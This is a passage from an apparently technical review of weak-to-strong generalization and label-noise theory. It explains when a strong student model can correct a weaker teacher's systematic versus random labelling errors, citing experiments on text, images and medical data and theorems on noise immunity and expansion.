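More labels can make up for a low RSS, as long as it is positive. The second term of the upper bound contains $1/\kappa$, so an RSS of 0.6 requires about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels as an RSS of 1 for the same guarantee. Cannings and colleagues derive the same factor, $(1-2\rho)^{-2}$, for the sampling error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the majority label of the most similar training examples. In that sense, a weak label with a 20% chance of error is worth about 0.36 of a correct one. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which concerns weak labels for medical images, converts weak labels to correct ones at a similar rate. It shows that in the long run adding weak labels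 never hurts if their errors are independent from one example to the next. That assumption fits the first row of the table, but not the second, where the teacher mislabels every input in two cells.

The RSS can exceed 1 if the inputs in a cell do not all have the same true label. Suppose 70% of the reviews in a cell are favourable and the teacher labels 90% of the cell's reviews favourable. The RSS is then 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the student needs fewer weak labels than it would correct ones to learn that "favourable" is the best single answer for the cell. It will still be wrong on the 30% that are unfavourable, as it would be after training on correct labels.

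These guarantees require fixed features, and finding $\epsilon$ also requires correct labels for at least a sample of inputs. The theory can therefore explain why a student improved, but it can't predict from weak labels alone whether a student will improve.

### Noise that leaves the best classifier unchanged

Much of the older theory assumes that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree, so the RSS is positive everywhere. The main theorem of Cannings and colleagues is an example. It assumes limits on the sum of the two flip rates at each input and on how much more often one class can flip than the other. The second limit is stricter where the true classes are hard to tell apart. Under these conditions, the excess error on the true labels is at most a constant times the excess error on the noisy ones. If labels flip uniformly at a rate of 20%, the constant is 1/0.6, the same as $1/\kappa$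 for an RSS of 0.6.

Zhu and colleagues work out exactly when a problem is immune to noise, meaning that the Bayes classifiers for clean and noisy labels agree at every input. If every input has one certain true class, the problem is immune if and only if that class is the most common noisy label at every input. The noise can depend on the input and favour some wrong classes over others. If the true class is itself uncertain, immunity is guaranteed for all class probabilities only if the errors at each input are also spread evenly over the wrong classes. The noise rate may still differ between inputs.

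With ten classes, uniform noise does not change the best classifier until 90% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with random wrong labels. Its accuracy was 84.9% when 85% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% when 90% were wrong.

A fixed teacher that makes any mistakes is not immune at the level of single inputs, because the true class is not the most common label on the inputs it gets wrong. At the level of cells, only the first of the table's four rows is immune.

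Teachers probably err most on borderline inputs, so the effect of noise near a decision boundary, the line where the best answer changes, is important. Results on this appear to conflict. Cannings and colleagues study label flips whose probability depends on how much an input looks like the other class, such as a doctor who is likelier to call a malignant tumour benign if it looks benign. They treat both classes symmetrically, so the boundary stays where it is. For a nearest-neighbour classifier in five dimensions, uniform flips at 10% should raise the excess error to 1.22 times its value with clean labels. If the flips instead mostly affect inputs that look like the other class, they can bring the labels closer to the best prediction, and in one such setting the excess error falls to 0.92 times its clean-label value. By contrast, Oyen (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the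 Shape of the Noise Distribution*, found that even a little noise aimed at decision boundaries can sharply reduce performance.

Whether the student can ignore the teacher's errors depends on whether they move the boundary. A teacher that is slightly too strict labels every lukewarm favourable review "unfavourable", so the RSS is 0 for those reviews, and a student that can represent the teacher's boundary will learn it. If the teacher is too strict about as often as it is too lenient on reviews that the student cannot tell apart, the boundary doesn't move and the student can ignore the errors.

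Even when label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, a training method can fail to find it. Cannings and colleagues show this with linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary after estimating the average and spread of each class. In their simulation, 90% of examples belong to one class and each label has a 30% chance of flipping. The nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible error rate, but linear discriminant analysis stays above it however much data it gets. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees cover methods that minimize the number of errors on the noisy labels, but fine-tuning a language model does this only approximately.

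Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, do not require the Bayes classifiers for clean and noisy labels to agree. Let $\rho$ be an upper limit, below 1, on the sum of the two flip rates at any input. They show that a learner that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most $3\rho$ plus a term that vanishes with more data, and that in the worst case no method can get below $\rho/16$. To prove the lower limit, they construct two problems that differ at a single input. "Yes" is slightly more likely at that input in one problem and "no" in the other, but noise makes the labels 50/50 in both, so no amount of noisy data can distinguish the two problems. Im and Grigas conclude that learning from noisy labels is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown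 noise rates* (2023) similarly finds that in most problems noisy labels do not determine the best classifier if the noise rates are unknown.

These bounds are much looser than those based on RSS. When the teacher's errors are spread evenly over the ten cells, $\rho$ is at least 0.2, so the bound of Im and Grigas allows an error of 60% or more, although the student makes no errors. If the teacher gets even one whole cell wrong, their assumption fails, so the bound does not apply.

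More recent noisy-label theory often keeps assumptions that a fixed teacher violates. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) bounds the error of neural networks when the noisy label depends only on the true label. This excludes a teacher that mislabels some favourable reviews but not others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* keeps the limit on flip rates described earlier. Theorists who study weak-to-strong generalization itself mostly use other conditions. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), these include whether mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours and whether easy and hard patterns occur in the same examples. A noise rate at each input does not describe these properties of the data and the student.

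### Human errors on photographs

Zhu and colleagues also tested ignoring the noise on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR collections of small photographs labeled by human annotators, whose mistakes are left in. They computed features with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the human labels. They kept the features fixed, as Burns and colleagues did in their image experiment.

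In the noisiest set of labels for the ten-class collection, 40.21% of the labels were wrong. The classifier trained on them still reached 95.71% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 99.25% for the same method trained on correct labels. If we treat the annotators as a teacher with 59.79% accuracy, the PGR is 0.91. ProMix, a method built to handle noisy labels, did slightly better on this set, with 96.34%. On the four less noisy sets, the simple method scored between 98.65% and 98.80% and beat every method on the leaderboard. It also scored highest on the hundred-class collection, with 83.17% against 73.79% for ProMix, though it reached 92.85% when trained on correct labels.

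To see why so many wrong labels reduced accuracy so little, Zhu and colleagues estimated the RSS. They fitted one linear classifier to the clean labels and another to the noisy ones, both on the DINOv2 features, and used the predicted probabilities as the two posteriors. They conjecture that the RSS is zero for at most 4% of the images, which is consistent with the 3.5 points of accuracy that the classifier lost to the noise. Because both posteriors came from linear classifiers on fixed features, the estimate describes the noise as the student could represent it. Each training photograph had a single label, which was either right or wrong.

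The result depended on keeping the features fixed. With a smaller DINOv2 model, the linear classifier trained on the noisiest labels reached 91.14% accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on these labels, accuracy fell to 67.42%, although the same fine-tuning on correct labels raised it from 96.09% to 98.23%. A network pretrained on ImageNet, however, gained almost three points from fine-tuning on the cleanest set of human labels. Weak-to-strong experiments on language models usually fine-tune the whole network, so they lack the protection that fixed features gave here.

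Human annotators' errors may also be easier to correct than a small model's. Annotators presumably misread photographs for reasons that have little to do with DINOv2's features, whereas small and large language models learn from similar text and may make related mistakes.

In one comparison, the same paper changes only the kind of noise. When half of the labels in the ten-class dataset were wrong at random, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features scored 99.11%. With artificial noise that depends on the image, it scored 74.67% with half of the labels wrong and 93.35% with 40% wrong.

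## Experiments that vary the structure of the errors

Several experiments on weak labels, like the last comparison by Zhu and colleagues, keep the number of mistakes fixed and change which labels are wrong. By the cell argument, if two sets of labels contain equally many mistakes, the student should learn more from the set whose mistakes its own features cannot single out.

### Teachers that the student can reproduce exactly

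The simplest test, by Burns and colleagues, used a single language model. They ran SciQ, a collection of science questions, through a mid-sized model of the GPT-4 family and stored the features it computed for each question. Every teacher and student was a linear probe on these features. A teacher trained on only the first $k$ features of 10,000 correctly labelled questions. It then labelled another 13,000 questions, and a student that used more features trained on those labels.

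Such a student can match its teacher exactly by giving the extra features no weight. It was only slightly more accurate than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the training data were limited and the method lightly penalized large weights.

The noise account predicts this result, since more data only brings such a student closer to its teacher.

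Next, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as each teacher's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. The noise account predicts this too, since no feature distinguishes a flipped question from an unflipped one and the flips average out.

The last version mixed the two kinds of error. The teacher used the first 300 features, and the researchers then flipped some of its labels at random. A student with all the features removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own, so its accuracy ended up close to the teacher's before the flips.

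This mixture shows that a positive PGR can be misleading, because a student can get one without correcting any systematic mistakes. Suppose the 300-feature teacher is 80% accurate, the strong ceiling is 90%, and we flip 20% of the teacher's labels at random. The labels are now right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that reproduces the teacher's original labels scores 80%. Its PGR is 12/22, or 0.55, measured against the flipped labels, and 0 measured against the original teacher.

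These tests used linear probes, while most weak-to-strong experiments fine-tune the whole network. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes and fine-tuned models followed similar trends, so using probes probably does not change the direction of the results.

### Flipping chosen labels

The same team also made several label sets for each text dataset, all with as many errors as a given weak model makes. They started from the correct labels and flipped them in one of five ways:

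- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between the sets, although all of them were equally accurate.

The cell argument explains why the choice matters so much. Take a group of questions that look alike to the student, where the right answer is "yes" for 55% of them. Even a student trained on correct labels gets only 55% right there. If we flip every label in the group, the student learns to answer "no" and gets 45% right, a loss of ten points. In a group where 99% of the answers are "yes", the student loses 98 points when we flip every label. Errors on questions that the strong model cannot answer should therefore do little harm relative to the ceiling, and errors that fill a group of easy questions should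 do the most. If we flip only a third of the labels in the easy group, the correct labels are still the majority and the student loses nothing. So to predict how much a given set of flips will hurt, we need to know how the student groups the questions, which we can only partly infer from the ceiling model's confidence.

The errors made by flipping the labels on the longest prompts are like the errors on the sarcastic reviews. To copy them, the student has to work out the right answer, notice that the prompt is long and give the opposite answer. A large language model can do all of this, so the noise account predicts that the student will copy them.

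In the training runs, a student trained on labels from a real weak model often generalized well at first and then began to learn the weak model's errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the labels were instead flipped on the longest prompts. When the flips were random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues worried that their students were unrealistically bad at imitation, because future models may know a great deal about how people judge things and could then easily predict and copy human errors. To test an extreme case, they had a speaker in every prompt give the weak label as their own opinion and ask what the model thinks, so the student could imitate the teacher just by repeating a word from its input.

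Almost all of the gain disappeared. Average PGR was 0.002 with naive training, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, an added term that reinforces the student's own confident answers, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. The second average has a large spread (±0.108), and the confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks.

The noise account predicts that naive training fails. When the input includes the weak label, all questions with the same weak label also have the same training label, so the classifier that best fits the data copies the weak label. The account does not cover the confidence loss. Presumably the student learns to copy the label so early that its own confident answers already match the teacher's.

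This test also shows that it matters how easily the student can copy the teacher. Given enough examples, the large student could probably have learned to predict the teacher's errors on the original tasks too, since it can tell any two texts apart. But it would have had to learn how a small model goes wrong, whereas in this test one word was enough. This supports the earlier suggestion to define a student's cells by what it treats alike after a given amount of training.

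### Equal error rates on medical images

*From Theory to Decision Rule* compares real and random label errors on three collections of medical images. The teacher is BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical figures and their captions, which labels the images without any training on the task. The researchers created the random errors by corrupting correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. The students are small image networks, smaller than the teacher, and they also get between 10 and 1,000 correct labels, so the experiment tests the effect of error structure but is not a weak-to-strong experiment in the usual sense.

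The scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the scores obtained with different numbers of correct labels.

| Task | Share of wrong labels | AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node tissue | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
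| Eight kinds of skin lesion | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Fifteen labels for chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

On tissue and skin images, BiomedCLIP's errors did much more damage than random ones, as the noise account predicts. Adding more of its labels lowered the student's score, whereas random errors would have averaged out. A student trained on 5,000 correct labels for tissue images scored 0.970. Its score fell to 0.954 when the researchers added 1,000 weak labels, to 0.937 with 5,000, and to 0.874 with 50,000.

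On chest X-rays the order reversed because most of the diseases are rare. Suppose 5% of 5,000 patients, or 250 people, have a disease. If we flip 28.3% of the labels at random, about 179 of the 250 are still marked as ill, but so are about 1,344 healthy people, so only 12% of the "ill" labels are correct. BiomedCLIP's errors were cruder but more useful. The researchers used it only to predict whether an X-ray looked abnormal, then used that prediction for all fifteen labels. An abnormal X-ray is more likely to show any particular disease, so the labels still ranked patients in roughly the right order. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid fills part of the lung, students scored 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random errors.

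This reversal does not contradict the noise account, but it does not follow from the account's results for unlimited data. Random flips below 50% leave the best classifier unchanged, but 5,000 labels were too few for the flips to cancel out on rare diseases.

One of the fifteen labels is "No Finding", meaning the X-ray is normal. On this label, a student trained on 50,000 weak labels and 50 correct ones had an AUC of 0.284, far worse than guessing, probably because the researchers used the abnormality score for this label too, so abnormal X-rays were treated as the most likely to be normal. The student learned the reversed rule, as it should when most of the labels are reversed.

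Human errors can have the same kind of structure. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that pretrained language models are robust to artificial noise but not to mistakes by human annotators. These mistakes depend on the text, so a model can learn them. By contrast, a classifier on fixed features largely ignored human mistakes in labeling the photographs of the previous section. The two results are compatible if annotators misread texts because of cues that language models also pick up, though neither study tested this directly.

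### How often students copy mistakes

In the experiments with real weak models, we can measure copying by the student's agreement with the teacher, the share of test inputs on which they give the same answer. For a yes/no task, let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $W$ the share of inputs where the student rejects a wrong label, and $R$ the share where it rejects a right one. Agreement is then $1 - W - R$, and the student's accuracy, as in the first section, is $a + W - R$.

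A perfect student would agree with the teacher on exactly the inputs the teacher labeled correctly, so its agreement would equal $a$. If agreement is higher than $a$, the student must have copied the teacher's mistakes on at least $\text{agreement} - a$ of all inputs. In the invented example of 100 questions from the first section, that minimum is 8 mistakes, and the student copied 15.

Burns and colleagues found that, with naive training, students' agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. This held for text tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for every model size. Students that beat their teachers were therefore still copying some of the teachers' errors.

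We can also subtract the two formulas:

$$\text{agreement} - \text{student accuracy} = (1 - a) - 2W.$$

The student's agreement with its training labels is lower than its accuracy exactly when it rejects more than half of the wrong labels. In the invented example it rejects half, so both figures are 78%. In a handful of settings, students trained with the confidence loss rejected more than half, so they matched the true answers more often than they matched their training labels.

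Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even without early stopping. The trend was strongest on inputs the teacher got wrong, and it also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of agreement. The researchers suggest that pretrained models cannot easily fit the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data, and they cite similar findings in distillation, where one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs.

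The noise account did not predict this trend. The earlier explanation, that larger models' groups follow the true answers more closely, would have to be tested with a separate measurement. On the tissue images, by contrast, student size made little difference when weak labels dominated the training data. Students with between 8 and 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to the teacher's 0.84. Most of them had learned their features from everyday photographs, so making them bigger gave them more capacity but probably not much more knowledge of tissue.

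### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Copying also increases during training. On reward modelling, the student's accuracy on true labels usually rose throughout training when teacher and student were close in size, but often peaked within the first pass through the data when the gap was large.

To measure how much overfitting to the weak labels hurts, Burns and colleagues checked each student against the true labels during training and picked the point where it did best. This improved PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the text tasks. Picking the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the gain, and the method isn't usable in practice because it needs the true labels that weak supervision is supposed to replace. On the text tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only part of the improvement, and stopping by true labels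 still gave a PGR 10 points higher. For large gaps between teacher and student, stopping by true labels beat stopping by weak labels by about 15 points with naive training and about 5 with the confidence loss.

Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, but it differs from the familiar kind, in which a network memorizes the labels of individual training examples. During its first pass through the training data, a student trains on each example only once, and the researchers measure its accuracy on other questions. It must therefore have learned something like a rule for how the teacher answers, which also applies to questions it has never seen. EleutherAI's blog post *weak to strong* draws the same distinction.

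Adding examples reduces memorization, because each label then has less influence, but it does not stop the student from learning the teacher's rule, since every additional weak label is further evidence for that rule.

EleutherAI describes this as a contest between the student's prior and the data. After pretraining, the student favours the true rule over the teacher's mistaken one, but the weak labels fit the teacher's rule better. If the true rule starts out 1,000 times as plausible to the student, and each training example makes the teacher's rule 1.1 times more plausible relative to it, the two rules become equally plausible after about 73 examples. After that, the student favours the teacher's rule. A model that learns by gradual adjustment does not literally compute these odds, but the example explains why the student improves before it adopts the teacher's mistakes. The early examples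 also help the student identify the task.

The noise account can explain a peak only if the cells shrink during training, as suggested earlier, and it does not predict when the peak will occur.

### Replications on open models

In 2024, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small open model, to teach the much larger Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a gain; on four others, teacher, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. The students trained with a confidence term and stopped early according to weak labels, so this tests weak-to-strong generalization rather than naive training. The noise account does not predict such frequent gains. It implies only that a gain requires the teacher to be mostly right in the groups that the student distinguishes, which was evidently the case here.

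Results in mathematics are more mixed. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large base models on solutions written by smaller chat models. With naive training, Llama 3 70B had a PGR of 7% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 36% on MATH, a harder benchmark. DeepSeek 67B had PGRs of 51% and 66%. They attribute the shortfall to overfitting to wrong labels.

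They then asked the teacher each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently. This raised the PGR of Llama 3 70B on GSM8K from 7% to 99%. The student's accuracy rose only from 75.2% to 80.3%, but the change in PGR was large because the teacher and the ceiling were less than six points apart.

This result shows that the discarded questions were harmful, but it does not show which errors the student had copied, because filtering changed the error rate, the structure of the errors and the mix of questions at the same time. The inconsistent questions were concentrated among the harder problems and in certain topics, so the teacher's errors on them may have been systematic even though they look random. At a strict threshold, filtering cut the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. If the teacher is wrong on most of the questions in a topic,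 the student cannot average those errors out.

Wen and colleagues deliberately removed easy cues from their tests. In the coding test, for example, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level so a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. Most of the existing methods they tuned reached a PGR of only about 0.2 across tests on chat preferences, mathematics and code. Predicting these results from the noise account requires measuring where the teacher's errors fall relative to the student's features.

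### Teachers and students that make different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the structure of the errors from another direction. They measured how similar the teacher's mistakes were to the student's before any training on weak labels. Their measure starts from how often two models agree and corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance. For yes/no answers, it reduces to

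$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions. If they actually match on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

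The study paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 text tasks, for 180 training runs. Students gained more on the tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain.

Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. The gain is measured from the untrained student's accuracy, and a student that starts out far behind its teacher both differs from it more and has more to gain. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant, but similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

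To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions by whether the teacher was right and whether the strong ceiling model was right. When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Since the tasks have two possible answers, it repeated the teacher's mistake on the other 28.1%. When the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute these correct answers to knowledge the student gained from its teacher. Some may be due to chance, because a ceiling model from a second training run would also get some of these questions right.

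The average accuracies suggest that there is more to gain than PGR assumes:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Strong ceiling plus what only the teacher knows | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. A student that also learned to answer every question the teacher gets right and the ceiling model gets wrong would beat the ceiling, with a PGR above 1.

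The noise account predicts the direction of the correlation. If the teacher errs on questions that the student already handles well, its wrong labels should fall among similar questions with right labels, and the student can overrule them. If the teacher and student err on the same questions, the student's features may contain nothing that contradicts the teacher. But the study measured the models' answers, not their features, and two models can miss the same question for different reasons. The authors also say that their evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

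Li and Cai make the same point mathematically. In their example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent most of the teachers' error.

A student is most similar to a teacher that is a copy of the same model. EleutherAI had each trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels. They hoped the new copy would at worst repeat the first student's mistakes and might improve on them, but two rounds did not consistently improve performance. This fits the noise account, since a copy of the same model can represent any error the first student makes.

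Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, found something similar with BAGEL-7B, an open model that can read and generate images. Three methods that reward the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers improved its scores on 17 benchmarks by 0.6% to 2.1% on average. When the model instead made up practice problems, choosing each answer and then creating an image to match it, the average improvement was 6.4%. The made-up problems differ from majority answers in more ways than their errors, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a majority vote among one model's answers cannot remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

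Independent errors may become harder to find as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. They did not compare weak teachers with strong students, but if the pattern also holds between generations of models, students will have fewer chances to correct their teachers.

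## When a student overrules wrong labels

Students in these experiments rejected some of their teachers' mistakes and copied others. Lang and colleagues call it pseudolabel correction when a student becomes more accurate than the weak labels on the inputs the teacher labelled. They prove that this must happen under a condition on inputs that closely resemble each other, such as two phrasings of one review. If the teacher labels one phrasing correctly and the other wrongly, a student that gives both the same answer has to disagree with one of the labels.

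### Why earlier bounds miss the gain

The theory that Lang and colleagues criticise comes from weak supervision with hand-written rules. For their film-review example, they use a theorem that Fu and colleagues proved in 2020 to calculate a bound of $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". This bound is larger than $\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 3/4, so it cannot show that the student improves on a useful rule.

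The formula measures how much uncertainty remains once we know the rule's verdict. Given only the verdict, the best estimate assigns it a probability of $1-\alpha$ and the opposite answer a probability of $\alpha$. If the rule is right about a review, the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so the two estimates are off by $2\alpha$ in total. If the rule is wrong, they are off by $2(1-\alpha)$. The average over all labelled reviews is $(1-\alpha)\cdot 2\alpha + \alpha\cdot 2(1-\alpha) = 4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This doesn't depend on the student, so a student that counts words and copies the rule has the same bound as the SentenceBERT student that improves on it.

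The triangle inequality from the theory of label noise does depend on the student, but only on how often it disagrees with its teacher. Let $D$ be that rate, and let $b$ be the share of the teacher's wrong labels that the student rejects. On a yes/no task, the previous section's formula for agreement then becomes

$$R(f) = D + \alpha(1 - 2b).$$

If we know nothing about $b$, we have to assume the worst case, $b = 0$, which gives the triangle inequality, $R(f) \le D + \alpha$. In the invented example of 100 questions, this bound allows 52 errors, but the student rejects half of the wrong labels and makes only 22. To get a tighter bound, we need a reason why $b$ cannot be small.

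### Neighbours and expansion

Lang and colleagues start from a neighbourhood function, which assigns to each input $x$ a set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ of neighbouring inputs. The function can be chosen freely as long as the relation is symmetric, so that if $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$. The neighbours of a text could be all its fluent paraphrases, or all inputs whose features lie within some distance of its own.

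Neighbourhood robustness describes whether the student $f$ treats neighbours alike. Let

$$r(f, x) = P\big(f(x') \neq f(x) \mid x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big)$$

be the chance that a random neighbour of $x$ gets a different label from $x$. The student is robust at $x$ if this chance is zero. It can be robust at an input and still be wrong about it, as long as it gives all the neighbours the same wrong label.

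Expansion describes how the teacher's right and wrong labels mix. The theory handles one true label at a time, so consider only favourable reviews. Let $G$ be the ones that the teacher labels correctly and $B$ the ones it labels wrongly. For a set $U$ of reviews in $G$, let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ contain every review that is a neighbour of at least one member of $U$. The reviews satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion if

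$$P\big(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid B\big) > c\,P(U \mid G) \quad\text{whenever}\quad P(U \mid G) > q.$$

If $c$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.1, then for any group that makes up half of the correctly labelled favourable reviews, more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones must be neighbours of some review in the group. Groups that make up 10% or less of $G$ are exempt.

Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that a student could produce, because requiring it of every possible set $U$ would be too strict. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of classifiers that the student could become. Each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ gives one set $U$, the inputs in $G$ where $f$ is both correct and robust. The same data can therefore expand for one kind of student and not for another.

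### The argument step by step

One review in the paper contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden." The rule labels it favourable because of the word "incredible". If we replace that word with "horrible", the meaning stays the same, but the rule correctly labels it unfavourable. A student that calls the second version unfavourable and treats paraphrases alike must also call the first unfavourable, despite its label.

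The general argument, for a student that is robust everywhere, goes like this.

1. The student fits most of the weak labels, so it gets most of $G$ right. Call that share $a$.
2. The student gives every neighbour of these inputs the same label. Any neighbour in $B$ has the same true label, so the student is right about it too, and the teacher is wrong.
3. If $a$ is above $q$, expansion guarantees that these neighbours make up more than a share $ca$ of $B$. The student therefore rejects more than a share $ca$ of the wrong labels, so $b > ca$.

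If the student accepts the teacher's wrong label on the "incredible" version, it must now either label the two versions differently, which makes it less robust, or call both favourable, which means rejecting the correct label on the other version.

Theorem 4.1 turns this into a bound. Every quantity in it refers to the labelled inputs with one particular true label, and $\alpha$ must be below 1/2. The theorem has two further conditions:

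- the sets described above satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion with $q < \frac{3}{4}(1 - 2\alpha)$
- the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label or is not robust is at most $\frac{1}{4}(1 - \alpha + 3c\alpha)$

The student's error then satisfies

$$R(f) \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ is not robust at } x).$$

Lang and colleagues kept these conditions in the published conference version.

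The theorem's bound on the student's error is the triangle inequality's bound minus $\frac{3}{2}c\alpha$, plus a penalty for inputs at which the student is not robust. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, $c$ is 0.9, and a fully robust student disagrees with 20% of the teacher's labels. By the triangle inequality, the student's error is at most 40%. By the theorem, it is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35), or 13%, which is less than the teacher's error.

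The factor 3/2 comes from the second condition. For a fully robust student, this condition guarantees that $a$ is at least 3/4. Then $b$ is at least $\frac{3}{4}c$, and the exact formula $D + \alpha(1-2b)$ gives the bound. Lang and colleagues also prove a version with other fractions. They chose 3/4 because the condition held in their data with that value.

The theorem guarantees that a fully robust student outperforms its teacher if $D$ is below $\frac{3}{2}c\alpha$. Expansion also means that $D$ must be at least about $c\alpha$, because the student cannot accept right labels without rejecting some of the wrong ones next to them. A student that corrects its teacher must therefore still disagree with the teacher on some labels at the end of training.

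### From no protection to random flips

The paper's appendix has a tighter version of the theorem, which it uses for all its calculations. With $c' = c/(1 - \alpha + c\alpha)$, it reads

$$R(f) \le \frac{D - \alpha(2c' - 1) + 2c'\alpha\,P(f \text{ is not robust at } x)}{1 - 2c'\alpha}.$$

If $c$ is 0, so is $c'$, and the bound becomes $D + \alpha$, the triangle inequality. If $c$ is 1 and the student is fully robust, it becomes $(D - \alpha)/(1 - 2\alpha)$, which is the first section's formula for random label flips, $\tilde{R} = \tau + (1-2\tau)R$, solved for the true error. As expansion increases, the bound therefore goes from giving no protection against the teacher's mistakes to giving the same protection as it would against random flips at the same rate.

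Lang and colleagues show that $c = 1$ arises in co-training, a method that Blum and Mitchell analysed in 1998. The teacher gets one part of each input and the student gets another, and the two parts are independent given the true label. If inputs count as neighbours when the student's part is identical, the student is automatically robust.

The ten-cell example shows what happens in between. Suppose that inputs in the same cell are neighbours, which makes the student fully robust, and that all ten cells have the same true label, since the theorem covers one label at a time. For the third row, nine of the ten cells each hold 1/9 of the correctly labelled inputs and 1/18 of the wrongly labelled ones, so $c$ is 1/2.

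| Where the 180 wrong labels fall | $c$ | $D$ | Theorem 4.1 | Tighter version | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in every cell | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All 90 in each of two cells | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All 90 in one cell, 10 in each of the other nine | 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 60 in each of three cells | 0 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The tighter version gives the student's exact error in every row, as the relative signal strength of the cells did. For a student with fixed cells, the two theories agree. The expansion theory also covers a student that can tell every input apart, because it allows neighbourhoods to overlap and lets the student sometimes treat neighbours differently.

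### Students that could copy the teacher exactly

The published version adds a proposition that the expansion condition fails if $\mathcal{F}$ is flexible enough to contain a classifier that reproduces the teacher on every labelled input. If a correctly labelled input has a wrongly labelled neighbour, this classifier gives the two different labels, so it is not robust at the correctly labelled input. The correctly labelled inputs at which it is robust therefore have no neighbours in $B$, and this set does not expand at all.

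The proof requires this set to be larger than $q$. If nearly every correctly labelled input has a wrongly labelled neighbour, the set may be too small for the expansion condition to cover it. The copier is then non-robust at too many inputs to meet the theorem's other condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A large language model can almost certainly express a smaller model's mistakes, so the theorem guarantees nothing if $\mathcal{F}$ contains everything the large model could compute. In their experiment, Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the classifiers that their training procedure produces from some sample of the data. Similarly, we earlier defined a student's cells by what it treats alike after a given amount of training. Lang and colleagues also cite work on distillation in which students did not match their teachers exactly despite having the capacity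 to do so, which may be due to how training searches for a solution. The abstract in Lang and colleagues' paper describes the strong model as "unable" to fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors, while the abstract on the conference's web page calls those mistakes "hard" to fit.

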